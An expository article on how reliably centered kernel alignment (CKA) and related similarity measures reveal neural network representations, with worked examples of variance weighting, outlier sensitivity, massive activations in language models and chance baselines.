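# How reliably CKA and similar measures reveal the internal representations of neural networks

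## Representations and how two of them are compared

Representational similarity measures are statistics that compare neural networks by their internal activity instead of their answers. A researcher feeds two networks the same inputs, records the internal activity of each, and computes a single similarity score, usually between 0 and 1. The approach has roots in neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a version in 2008 for comparing brains with each other and with models. In machine learning, the usual choice since 2019 has been centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) adapted from earlier work on kernel methods. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call CKA "a dominant tool", although they object to much of how people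 use it.

Researchers use these scores to study how training unfolds, what extra width or depth adds, whether image and language models come to represent the world in similar ways, and how closely a model resembles a brain. Some engineers now also use them in training. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), for example, uses CKA to keep the activations of a compressed language model geometrically similar to those of the original. All these uses assume that the score reveals something about the inside of a network, but how much it reveals depends on what it is computed from.

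### From layers to a table of numbers

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. Each number in the new list is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector for that input. A layer with 768 neurons therefore represents each picture or sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space.

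Stacking a layer's activation vectors for n inputs gives an activation matrix, X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's representation at a layer as this matrix. This definition does not imply that the network "represents" anything in a richer sense, and a different set of inputs gives a different representation of the same layer.

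An output embedding is the vector a model produces for an input at or near its last layer. Companies sell access to these vectors for search and similar uses but keep the earlier layers on their own servers, so for many models outsiders can get only the output embedding.

Comparing two activation matrices, X from one network and Y from another, entry by entry fails because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. If two neurons in a layer are swapped, along with the weights attached to them, the network still computes the same function. Nothing makes two training runs from different random starting weights put similar neurons in the same columns, and the two matrices may not even have the same number of columns.

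Researchers have tried to match individual neurons across networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) paired neurons in two image networks that differed in their random starting weights. They found that groups of neurons in one network matched groups in the other. In one cluster, four neurons from the first network and three from the second had all learned similar features. Matches are even rarer in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) took five independently trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found each neuron's most correlated partner in the other versions. They then subtracted the correlation that the neuron reaches with a randomly rotated layer, in which single neurons have no special status. In one of the models, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, had an excess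 correlation above 0.5. The exact share means little because there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron shared. Some neurons recur, but a comparison that relied on them would leave out most of the network.

### Building CKA

Kornblith and colleagues avoid having to match neurons between networks by first comparing inputs within each network. They then check whether the two networks have similar patterns of similarity between inputs. For example, if network A places two photos of dogs close together and far from a photo of a truck, they check whether network B does too.

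The calculation first centers X and Y by subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the n inputs. It then forms a Gram matrix for each network, K = XXᵀ for the first and L = YYᵀ for the second. The entry in row i and column j of K is the dot product of the centered activation vectors of inputs i and j. It is large and positive when the two inputs' activations differ from the average in the same direction, and negative when they differ in opposite directions. Both Gram matrices are n × n regardless of the layers' widths, and reordering the neurons doesn't change them.

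Last, unroll each Gram matrix into one long list of n² numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists: multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists. That cosine is linear CKA. In matrix notation it reads

CKA = tr(KHLH) / √( tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH) ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the centering matrix (I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix full of ones). Multiplying by H on both sides centers a Gram matrix directly, for anyone who skipped the step of centering the columns.

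The numerator of CKA, divided by (n − 1)², is the standard estimate of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues devised in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are statistically independent. With plain dot products, HSIC equals the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron of one layer and every neuron of the other. Multiplying all activations by ten increases HSIC, which makes it awkward as a measure of similarity. CKA removes this dependence on scale because its denominator contains the HSIC of each network with itself. The factors of (n − 1)² cancel.

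The connection to covariances leads to the other common form of the formula. For centered X and Y,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The two forms agree because tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖². One form works through pairs of inputs and the other through pairs of neurons, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience. For 50,000 inputs and 768 neurons, the second needs tables of 768 by 768, where a Gram matrix would have 2.5 billion entries.

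Suppose network A maps four inputs to the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Network B stretches the first axis threefold, so it maps the same inputs to (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Both sets already average zero. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 4 and 4, YᵀY with 36 and 4, and YᵀX with 12 and 4. The numerator of CKA is 12² + 4² = 160 and the denominator is √(4² + 4²) · √(36² + 4²) ≈ 204.9, so CKA is about 0.78.

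The same corners also show why centering is needed. Moving both shapes ten units along each axis and skipping the centering gives a cosine of 0.99, even though the shapes are no more alike than before. Every vector now points in roughly the same direction away from the origin, and this shared offset dominates the dot products.

A score of 1 means that the two centered Gram matrices are proportional, and a score of 0 means that no neuron of one network covaries with any neuron of the other over these inputs. There is no natural threshold for "similar" between these two values, so a score of 0.78 can't be judged high or low on its own.

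### The other measures

CKA has many variants and alternatives. RBF-kernel CKA replaces the dot product with a similarity that decays with distance d, exp(−d²/2σ²), so a small bandwidth σ emphasizes close pairs. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs and found that the results were mostly close to those of linear CKA. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, builds a table of pairwise dissimilarities for each network and correlates the two tables, typically by rank.

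Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Researchers often average all these correlations to summarize the similarity. SVCCA first discards the directions in which the activations barely vary, usually keeping 99% of the variance, and then runs CCA on the rest.

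Procrustes distance measures the gap that remains after one cloud of points is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. Neighbour overlap (mKNN) ignores most distances. For each input, it finds the k nearest inputs in each network and calculates the fraction that the two lists have in common, then averages that fraction over all inputs.

Here is how these measures score the square against the stretched square:

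| Measure | Result | Value for perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 1 |
| RBF-kernel CKA, σ equal to the median distance | 0.78 | 1 |
| RSA, rank correlation of Euclidean distances | 0.87 | 1 |
| CCA and SVCCA | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 4 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |

All of these results are correct. CCA gives a perfect score because re-mixing the neurons can undo the stretch. Neighbour overlap is also perfect because each corner keeps the same two nearest corners. The Procrustes distance is 4 because each of the four corners sits two units from its counterpart, and no rotation brings them closer overall.

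A probe, unlike a similarity measure, is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on one layer's activations to test what information can be read from them. A probe for "left side or right side" would be perfectly accurate on both shapes. This would show that both networks carry that information, but not how similar the two arrangements are in other respects.

### Choices that come before the score

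The statement "the two models have a CKA of 0.8" omits many of the choices behind the score. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists five things that researchers control in a comparison: the data, the systems, the measurements, any further processing of those measurements, and the function that produces the score. For two given networks, the main choices are the inputs, the layer, how to turn activations into rows, and the measure.

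A CKA score depends on the sample of inputs used to compute it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states formally that a score computed on finitely many inputs establishes only how similar the networks' representations of those inputs are, unless the inputs determine the networks' behaviour on the whole task. For example, two networks could represent photos of animals similarly but X-rays differently.

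The researcher also chooses how to pair the inputs given to the two models. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) compares small models that predict properties of permutations (reorderings of a list). Some of these properties are related through a transformation of the permutation. For example, a permutation's "recoils" are the "descents" (places where the next entry is smaller) of its inverse. The study recorded activations for 4,096 permutations. For all eight pairs of models trained on related properties, CKA was higher when one model received the suitably transformed permutation than when both received the same permutation or when one received a control transformation. Comparing the models only on identical inputs would have missed some of the similarity between them.

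The choice of layer can change how similar two models appear. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations* (2026) compares models for database tables, pretrained on different synthetic data. For the least similar pair, CKA averages 0.81 over the first six blocks of layers and 0.41 over the last six. Studies that report one number per pair of models therefore have to combine the scores from many layer pairs. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) mainly reports the average over all layer pairs, while several well-known studies take the maximum. The average and the maximum are not comparable, even when both are labeled "CKA".

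At each layer, a language model produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word), so a sentence of twenty tokens yields twenty vectors. Researchers must decide how to turn these vectors into rows of the activation matrix, and each choice gives a different matrix from the same model and text. The study of permutations keeps only the vector from the position just before the token that names the property. Other researchers average over all tokens. *Beyond Output Matching* treats every token as a row, and the study of database models gives each of about 20,000 table cells its own row.

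Such differences can lead studies to disagree. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, examine four studies that drew conflicting conclusions about the same pretrained models. They attribute the conflict to the measures and settings used: the number of inputs, the number of neighbours, the choice of layers, and the correction for chance.

### What "reliable" can mean

Kornblith and colleagues concede that measuring the similarity of representations is "an ill-defined problem", since it is not clear which aspects of a representation should count. Whether a measure reliably reveals what is inside a network is therefore a separate question for each aspect, and a good result for one does not carry over to the others.

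A CKA score computed from a limited set of inputs may differ from the score that unlimited inputs of the same kind would give. The usual HSIC estimate is biased when there are few inputs. Le Song and colleagues published an unbiased estimate in 2007, and versions of CKA that use it are called debiased CKA. For the square and its stretched copy, debiased CKA is 0.59, while the standard formula gives 0.78. That example is extreme because it has only four inputs, but Klabunde and colleagues point out that the correction matters especially when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, which is common in large models. Muttenthaler and colleagues consider the name "CKA" ambiguous unless a paper specifies its HSIC estimator. A related worry is how high a score two networks can reach by chance.

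Even an accurately estimated similarity score can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine two systems that carry the same two signals. In one system, 99% of the neurons carry signal A and 1% carry signal B, and in the other the proportions are reversed. Linear regression can predict one system perfectly from the other because each contains both signals, but RSA rates them as very dissimilar. Linear CKA is also low. With 100 neurons in each system and uncorrelated signals of equal strength, it is 198/9802, or about 0.02. CKA is therefore unsuitable here for testing whether the same information is present, and regression is unsuitable for finding what dominates the activity.

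*Contravariance Theory* proves a general version of this. If we duplicate one neuron many times in one network and a different neuron many times in the other, and divide each neuron's outgoing weights among its copies, both networks still compute the same function, but their linear CKA can fall toward zero. Since networks that behave identically can have a low score, the hardest question is whether we can infer anything about the computation from the score.

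Researchers often want CKA to show whether networks perform similar computations. The study of database models uses CKA because similar weights do not guarantee similar computations, and it calls the model with the lowest late-layer scores a "functional outlier". That label needs evidence beyond the CKA scores. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) interprets high CKA between the late layers of one network more carefully, as a sign that these layers refine the features little, and adds that high CKA does not make one layer a literal copy of another.

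*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest evidence of a gap between representation and computation. A small network learned to classify strings of binary digits by two unrelated features, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It classified new data correctly on both, using the same kind of linear readout for each. Yet in the layer just before that readout, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Under RSA, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to one another, although they had all learned the same task. RSA barely detects the hard feature because the easy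 one supplies most of the variance, and linear CKA also gives the most weight to the directions of largest variance.

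## What CKA ignores and what it weights most

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to give more weight to directions of large variance. Before introducing CKA, they make a case for which differences between two activation matrices a measure should ignore, and the weighting follows from that choice.

### Which differences to ignore

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to one of the representations never changes the score. Linear CKA is invariant to rotating or reflecting the cloud of points and to rescaling all activations together, but not to stretching one axis more than another, as the square and its stretched copy showed. CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, which means multiplying the activation matrix by any square matrix A that has an inverse A⁻¹ to undo its effect.

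Maithra Raghu and colleagues made a good argument for CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations in 2017, when they introduced SVCCA. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β is a constant offset and σ is a nonlinear function. Replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W, for an invertible matrix A, leaves that layer's output and everything after it unchanged, because XAA⁻¹W = XW. If the next layer can undo A, it seems odd for a similarity score to depend on A.

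Kornblith and colleagues respond with a theorem about two activation matrices, X and Y, each with n inputs and p neurons, where p is at least n. If both matrices have rank n, meaning that no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others, then any measure that is invariant to all invertible linear transformations gives X and Y the same score against every representation Z.

The proof is short. X has n rows of p numbers. Add p − n independent rows perpendicular to the existing ones, which makes a square, invertible matrix X′. Do the same to Y to get Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of that equation read XA = Y. The measure ignores A, so its score for X and Z equals its score for XA and Z, which is its score for Y and Z. (Centering lowers the rank to n − 1 at most, and the same argument then works from a width of n − 1.)

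For a layer with 4,096 neurons and a sample of 2,000 sentences, such a measure typically couldn't tell a trained network from a random one. Using more inputs solves this, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are examples in the training set.

Their second argument holds for any number of inputs. A affects training even if it need not affect the final function. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes its fastest progress along the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most, so if A stretches some directions more than others, it changes what the next layer learns first. Scale also seems to be informative. Networks with different random starting weights develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance), and distances between activation vectors are useful for tasks such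 as transferring the style of one picture to another. A measure that ignores scale would give two networks that match only in their largest components the same score as two that match only in their smallest.

A measure that ignores rotations, reflections and the scale of each neuron separately also ignores every invertible linear transformation, because every invertible matrix factors into a rotation or reflection, a rescaling of individual axes, and another rotation or reflection. The theorem therefore applies to such a measure too.

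These arguments don't settle the matter for every use. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, note that inputs often do outnumber neurons in small networks and in the narrow last layers of large ones. They see no reason to rule out invariance to all invertible linear transformations in those cases. When they multiplied artificial activations by random invertible matrices, CKA could fall to about 0, even though a linear layer could have restored the originals exactly. To test whether two layers carry the same linearly readable information, it is probably better to use a measure that ignores such transformations and to collect enough inputs for it.

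### Variance as weight

Principal component analysis splits a centered activation matrix into components. Each component i of X has a variance λᵢ and a pattern uᵢ, a list of n numbers that records how strongly each input expresses the component, scaled to length 1. Write μⱼ and wⱼ for the variances and patterns of Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · wⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) ).

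The term (uᵢ · wⱼ)² is the squared correlation between the two patterns. It is 1 if they are identical up to sign and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Linear CKA adds up these squared correlations over all pairs of components, weighting each by the product of the two variances. The variances are 1 and 1 for the square, and 9 and 1 for the stretched copy. Matching patterns correlate perfectly, so CKA is (9 + 1) / (√2 · √82), or 0.78 as before. Setting every variance to 1 and dividing the sum by the number of components instead gives the mean squared correlation of CCA, which weights all components equally.

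This weighting can hide the loss of an important low-variance feature. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features with variances 100 and 1. If we delete the second feature and compare the result with the original layer, CKA is 100 · 100 / (√(100² + 1²) · 100), or about 0.99995. The score would be the same even if the second feature alone carried the label that the network has to predict. Deleting the first feature instead would keep the label information but give a CKA of only 0.01.

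CKA weights a component that both networks share by the square of its variance, because the variance enters once for each network. If the networks share one component with variance 10 and ninety with variance 1, the large one holds 10% of the variance but gets 53% of the weight (100 of the 190 units in the sum of squares). By the same arithmetic, the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment would get roughly a hundredth of the easy feature's weight if each occupied a single direction.

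The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², measures how evenly variance is spread across components. It equals the number of components if all have the same variance and approaches 1 if a single component dominates. In the example with ninety-one components, it is 100² / 190, or about 53. For the features with variances 100 and 1, it is 1.02, and CKA does treat that layer as almost one-dimensional.

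Real networks also agree mainly on their largest components. Kornblith and colleagues trained two networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, and examined how the Gram matrix of one acted on the components of the other. The two Gram matrices acted similarly on the large components, but these made up far fewer dimensions than the layer had. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 neurons, the shared part had about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes. A high CKA in that layer is good evidence that both networks separate the ten classes similarly, but it doesn't show much about whether they agree in the other fifty or so dimensions.

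### How much a high score guarantees

If low-variance components count for so little, data should be able to reach a high CKA without them. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) constructed such data in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They used electrode recordings from five experiments on monkeys as reference data. For each experiment, they generated random noise of the same shape as the recordings and had an optimizer adjust it step by step to make it more similar to them. During the optimization, they tested whether a simple classifier could read the experiment's variables from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the color of moving dots or to their direction.

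For one recording, from a region called the frontal eye field, CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the classifier still did worse on the artificial data than on the real recording. Plain linear regression had the same problem. For a recording from the prefrontal cortex, the score at which artificial data became about as informative as the real data ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. This threshold also varied between recordings for the same measure. A Procrustes score of 0.5, where 1 is perfect, could be good enough for the prefrontal recording, but the frontal eye field recording needed more than 0.8.

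The order in which the artificial data acquired the components of the recordings helps explain this. Under every measure, the component with the largest variance came first. Smaller components followed at moderate scores when the optimizer maximized Procrustes similarity, but only at very high scores when it maximized CKA. With a simple reference set of two components with equal variance, the data acquired both at a similar pace across measures, and the measures diverged as the second component's variance shrank. Random numbers with the same variances as the recordings closely reproduced the pattern, so the spread of variance seems to matter much more here than anything specific to brains.

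Cloos and colleagues also derive the difference mathematically. They replace component k of a dataset with unrelated noise of equal variance and compare the result with the original. With many inputs,

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²,

NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ.

Normalized Bures similarity (NBS) is the cosine of the angle that the angular version of Procrustes distance measures. When a component is damaged, NBS falls in proportion to that component's variance, while CKA falls in proportion to the square of the variance. For the two features with variances 100 and 1, ruining the small one leaves CKA at 0.9999 and NBS at 0.990. Cloos and colleagues convert the angle into a score between 0 and 1, which magnifies small departures from perfect agreement and gives 0.91 for Procrustes. The same conversion lowers CKA too, but only to 0.991.

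When Cloos and colleagues optimized two scores at once, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with much lower Procrustes scores. *Contravariance Theory* proves that a linear CKA near 1 forces the Procrustes error, after rescaling, to be small. The two results are consistent because CKA must be very close to 1 for the proof to apply when a layer has many weak components. Suppose a layer has one component with variance 100 and a thousand with variance 1, and all the weak patterns are replaced with unrelated ones. CKA is then 10,000 / 11,000, or 0.91, which most readers would call high, while NBS is 100 / 1,100, or 0.09.

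These datasets are artificial, and gradient-based optimization may reach a high score in a way that no trained network would, a limitation that Cloos and colleagues acknowledge. But the formulas, which don't depend on the optimizer, show that CKA can be high even when small components are lost, so we can't tell from the score whether two real networks differ in that way. In 2021, Frances Ding and colleagues found that deleting such components from real networks can make probes perform worse while barely changing CKA.

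### Moving part of the data

CKA can also be low for two representations that agree in almost every respect. Davari and colleagues prove this for what they call subset translation, in which some points of a copied representation stay in place and all the others move the same distance in the same direction.

Let X be a centered activation matrix for n inputs, and let S be a subset containing a share ρ of the inputs. Let Y be the matrix produced by moving every point outside S a distance c in a direction v. The mean of Y is (1 − ρ)c v. Centering Y subtracts this mean, so the points in S end up displaced from their original positions by −(1 − ρ)c along v, and the others by +ρc.

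As c grows, these displacements dominate the original positions. Let a be the list of n numbers with −(1 − ρ) for each input in S and ρ for every other input. The Gram matrix of Y then approaches c²aaᵀ, which depends only on which of the two groups each input belongs to. Y still contains all the finer structure, but that structure's share of the Gram matrix shrinks toward zero.

CKA is the cosine between this table and K, the Gram matrix of X, and it has three ingredients:

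1. The length of c²aaᵀ is c² times the sum of the squared entries of a. That sum is nρ(1 − ρ)² + n(1 − ρ)ρ², which simplifies to nρ(1 − ρ).
2. Multiplying K and c²aaᵀ entry by entry and adding up gives c²‖Xᵀa‖². Because X is centered, the points outside S add up to minus the sum of the points in S. Xᵀa is therefore −nρm, where m is the mean of S in the original data, and the whole product is c²n²ρ²‖m‖².
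3. The length of K is n√(Σλᵢ²). The variances λᵢ add up to the average squared length of an activation vector, E‖x‖², so by the definition of the participation ratio (PR) the length of K is also nE‖x‖² / √PR.

Dividing the second quantity by the product of the other two cancels c² and n² and leaves the theorem of Davari and colleagues:

CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √PR.

The limit depends on how many points stayed in place, how far their mean was from the overall mean, and how many directions the variance was originally spread across, but not on the direction v.

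A single outlier can bring CKA close to zero. Let S be one typical point among 10,000 inputs, with a squared length that is about average. After centering, moving every other point away from S is the same as moving S away from them. The first factor is about 1/10,000, the second is about 1, and the third is 10 if the participation ratio is 100. CKA therefore falls to about 0.001, although the other 9,999 points have kept their positions relative to one another.

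CKA approaches that value only when the outlier is very far away. With the same numbers and a random direction, CKA is still about 0.7 when the outlier is 30 times the typical vector length away, and about 0.1 at 100 times. An activation vector that extreme would be surprising in most image networks. Moving a larger group of points lowers CKA at much shorter distances. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. Linear CKA between the original and shifted points quickly fell below 0.2 (the formula gives a limit of about 0.11). CKA with an RBF kernel also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth was the median distance between points or half of it. At a fifth of the median it didn't change at all, but Kornblith and colleagues had found such a narrow kernel less accurate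 at matching corresponding layers across networks.

Davari and colleagues then repeated the test on a real network, using its activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images at the last layer before the output. A linear classifier fitted to these activations sorted about 91% of the images correctly. They then moved all the images of one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly dropped to about 0, while a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving just one image also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much farther. Such shifts would not affect a following layer whose weights were perpendicular to the direction of the shift.

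Davari and colleagues regard the low score as misleading because the neighbourhoods within each group and the boundaries between classes survive. The geometry has still changed, since nearly all the variance in the shifted copy lies between the two groups, and the low CKA correctly reflects that change. But it would be wrong to conclude from the score that the two representations sort the inputs differently or support different classifications.

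How often this matters depends on how often networks shift part of their data in this way. Davari and colleagues made the shifts by hand, and they write that such transformations "are not necessarily encountered in many applications". They say they do not want to cast doubt on CKA in general, but they recommend particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, as with downloaded pretrained models. Natural examples do exist; for example, a few dominant images cause the blocks of similar layers that CKA shows in large image networks.

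Like outliers, noise can lower CKA even when the original signal is fully preserved. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives this for two copies of a representation, one of which also contains strong noise spread evenly over a very large number of directions. The noise makes every input roughly perpendicular to every other, and CKA approaches √(participation ratio / number of inputs). With a participation ratio of 100 and 10,000 inputs, that is 0.1.

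### Very large activations in language models

An outlier lowers CKA if only one of the two representations has it, but raises CKA if both do. For example, if two unrelated clouds of 10,000 points each have a participation ratio of 100, moving the same input 100 typical lengths away in both raises their CKA from near 0 to about 0.97. The displacements don't have to point in similar directions, because a Gram matrix records only that this input is far from all the others.

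Language models routinely produce such outliers. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts a definition by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), nearly all models in its tests develop massive activations at the first token of a text, whatever that token is. The model's attention mechanism normally mixes information between tokens, but the first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. Periods and line breaks can also develop massive activations.

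The affected tokens also end up in almost the same place. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) collected activation vectors with a length above 500 and found an average angle of only 3.1 degrees between any two of them. Within a model, the direction was the same regardless of the text, the layer or the token's position. If every token is a row of the activation matrix, the first tokens of all the texts therefore form a tight cluster far from the other tokens, which is a naturally occurring subset translation.

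Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a lower bound on how strongly one such token shapes a layer. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the others line up with the first. The largest eigenvalue of the uncentered Gram matrix is then at least M + αR, so when M is far larger than R, a single direction holds almost all of the vectors' total squared length. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, they found that this happens mostly in the middle layers. To test the cause, they removed the contribution that one component of the first layer makes to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, a model from Meta. The entropy of the middle layers, a measure of how widely variance is spread, normally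 falls to 0.02 bits, but after the removal it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues study compression and do not calculate CKA, but we can use the eigenvalue form to estimate how their findings would affect it. Suppose each text has 512 tokens and the first token's vector lies 100 typical vector lengths from the rest, a ratio in line with what they report for LLaMA3 8B. The direction toward the first tokens then has about twenty times as much variance as all other directions combined. If the participation ratio of the remaining tokens is 100, that one direction supplies more than 99.99% of the weight in CKA. Any two models with this property would score close to 1, and we could conclude from the score only that both represent first tokens very differently from other tokens.

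Whether this happens depends on the model and on the choice of rows. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. In models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two components explained 50 to 90% of the variance there. Other models, including Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds. The largest activations in Llama-3-8B only reached 30 to 40, even though Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a huge first-token vector in the same model. The two studies may have recorded different tokens. Leaving out the first token avoids most of the problem. Averaging over all tokens may not, since the average for a text of T tokens still contains 1/T of the first token's vector. If the texts differ in length, the direction with the most variance could mostly reflect length.

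The most direct evidence on CKA comes from *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the internal activations of the larger Qwen3-4B. Before training, they compared the two models on tokens from 200 texts and found a linear CKA of up to 0.99 between the middle layers, even though the small model scored 24.5% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the large one scored 82.9%. CKA also didn't help match layers between the models, because the middle layers of one had almost equal CKA with many layers of the other.

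Yang and colleagues traced the high scores to a few neurons. In each of the five models they examined, the neuron with the largest average activation was 32 to 83 times as active as the median neuron. They removed the top 1% of neurons, 20 of 2,048 in the small model and 25 of 2,560 in the large one, and recalculated CKA for all pairs of layers. Each layer of the small model then tended to match best with a layer nearer the same relative depth in the large one. The last layers matched weakly, with a CKA of 0.38. Removing about 1% of neurons can therefore change whether two models look nearly identical or clearly different.

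Removing the largest neurons is becoming a common precaution, but there is no agreed method. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2's activations on clean and corrupted text and dropped the five neurons with the highest variance on the clean text, citing Davari and colleagues. Yang and colleagues instead ranked neurons by average size and dropped a fixed percentage. Ranking by variance seems better suited to CKA, because centering already removes most of the influence of a neuron that is large on average but hardly varies.

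Both rules select individual neurons, so the corrected score depends on the choice of axes and is no longer invariant to rotation, the property that Kornblith and colleagues wanted. Removing neurons also assumes that they are a nuisance. When Yang and colleagues excluded them from the training objective that pulled the small model's activations toward the large one's, the small model's final MATH-500 score fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. This experiment tested a training method rather than what the neurons do, but it is a reason to report CKA both with and without them.

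## How much similarity arises by chance

Two networks with nothing in common can get a high CKA if the researcher compares them on too few inputs. The researcher can measure this effect by shuffling the rows of one network's activation matrix, so that they no longer line up with the same inputs in the other's, and calculating CKA again. The average CKA over all possible shuffles is the chance baseline.

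### Where the chance score comes from

The baseline is above zero mainly because of the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself, which is the vector's squared length and so is never negative. Shuffling the inputs reorders these entries but keeps them on the diagonal, so the measure always multiplies nonnegative entries in one matrix by nonnegative entries in the other.

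Write K and L for the centered Gram matrices of m inputs. After a random shuffle, the products on the diagonal add up to tr(K) · tr(L)/m on average. Centering makes all the entries of each table add up to zero, so the entries off the diagonal add up to −tr(K) and −tr(L). Their products contribute another tr(K) · tr(L)/(m(m − 1)), which brings the total to tr(K) · tr(L)/(m − 1). Dividing by the lengths of both tables gives

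average CKA after shuffling = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (m − 1),

where PR_A and PR_B are the participation ratios of the two representations. Shi and colleagues state this result, which is exact for any two layers, and credit it to older work on the RV coefficient, a statistic identical to linear CKA.

If both participation ratios are 100, the baseline is 0.1 with 1,001 inputs and 0.5 with 201. The baseline can't exceed 1, because the formula uses the participation ratio of the sampled inputs, which is at most m − 1. It approaches 1 in very wide layers with evenly spread variance. In both networks, every input is then almost perpendicular to every other, so the two Gram matrices are nearly the same.

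Gröger and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of width. For random activations with equal variance in all d directions, they find that the baseline grows roughly as d/n, where n is the number of inputs. Wider models therefore look more similar on the same inputs. They confirmed this on two families of image models whose members differ only in width. With 1,024 images, the score that shuffled pairs rarely exceeded rose with the combined width of the two models (a correlation of 0.88). Extra width raises the baseline only if it raises the participation ratio, so duplicating every neuron leaves the baseline unchanged.

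Chance also raises CKA when two networks really are similar. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations that each mix a shared random signal with private noise. If the mix is half and half, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, standard CKA is about 0.63, and it approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows further.

Noise can raise CKA as well as lower it. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that standard CKA went up when random noise was added to a language model's representations. Noise spread over many directions increases the participation ratio, which raises the chance baseline. Strong noise moves the score toward that baseline, so the score falls if the two representations were very similar to begin with and rises if they were not.

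Neighbour overlap has a much simpler baseline, which averages k/(m − 1). After a shuffle, an input's k neighbours in the second network are a random choice from the m − 1 other inputs, so each of its neighbours in the first network has a k/(m − 1) chance of being among them.

| Number of inputs | CKA, both participation ratios 10 | CKA, both participation ratios 100 | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
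| 201 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

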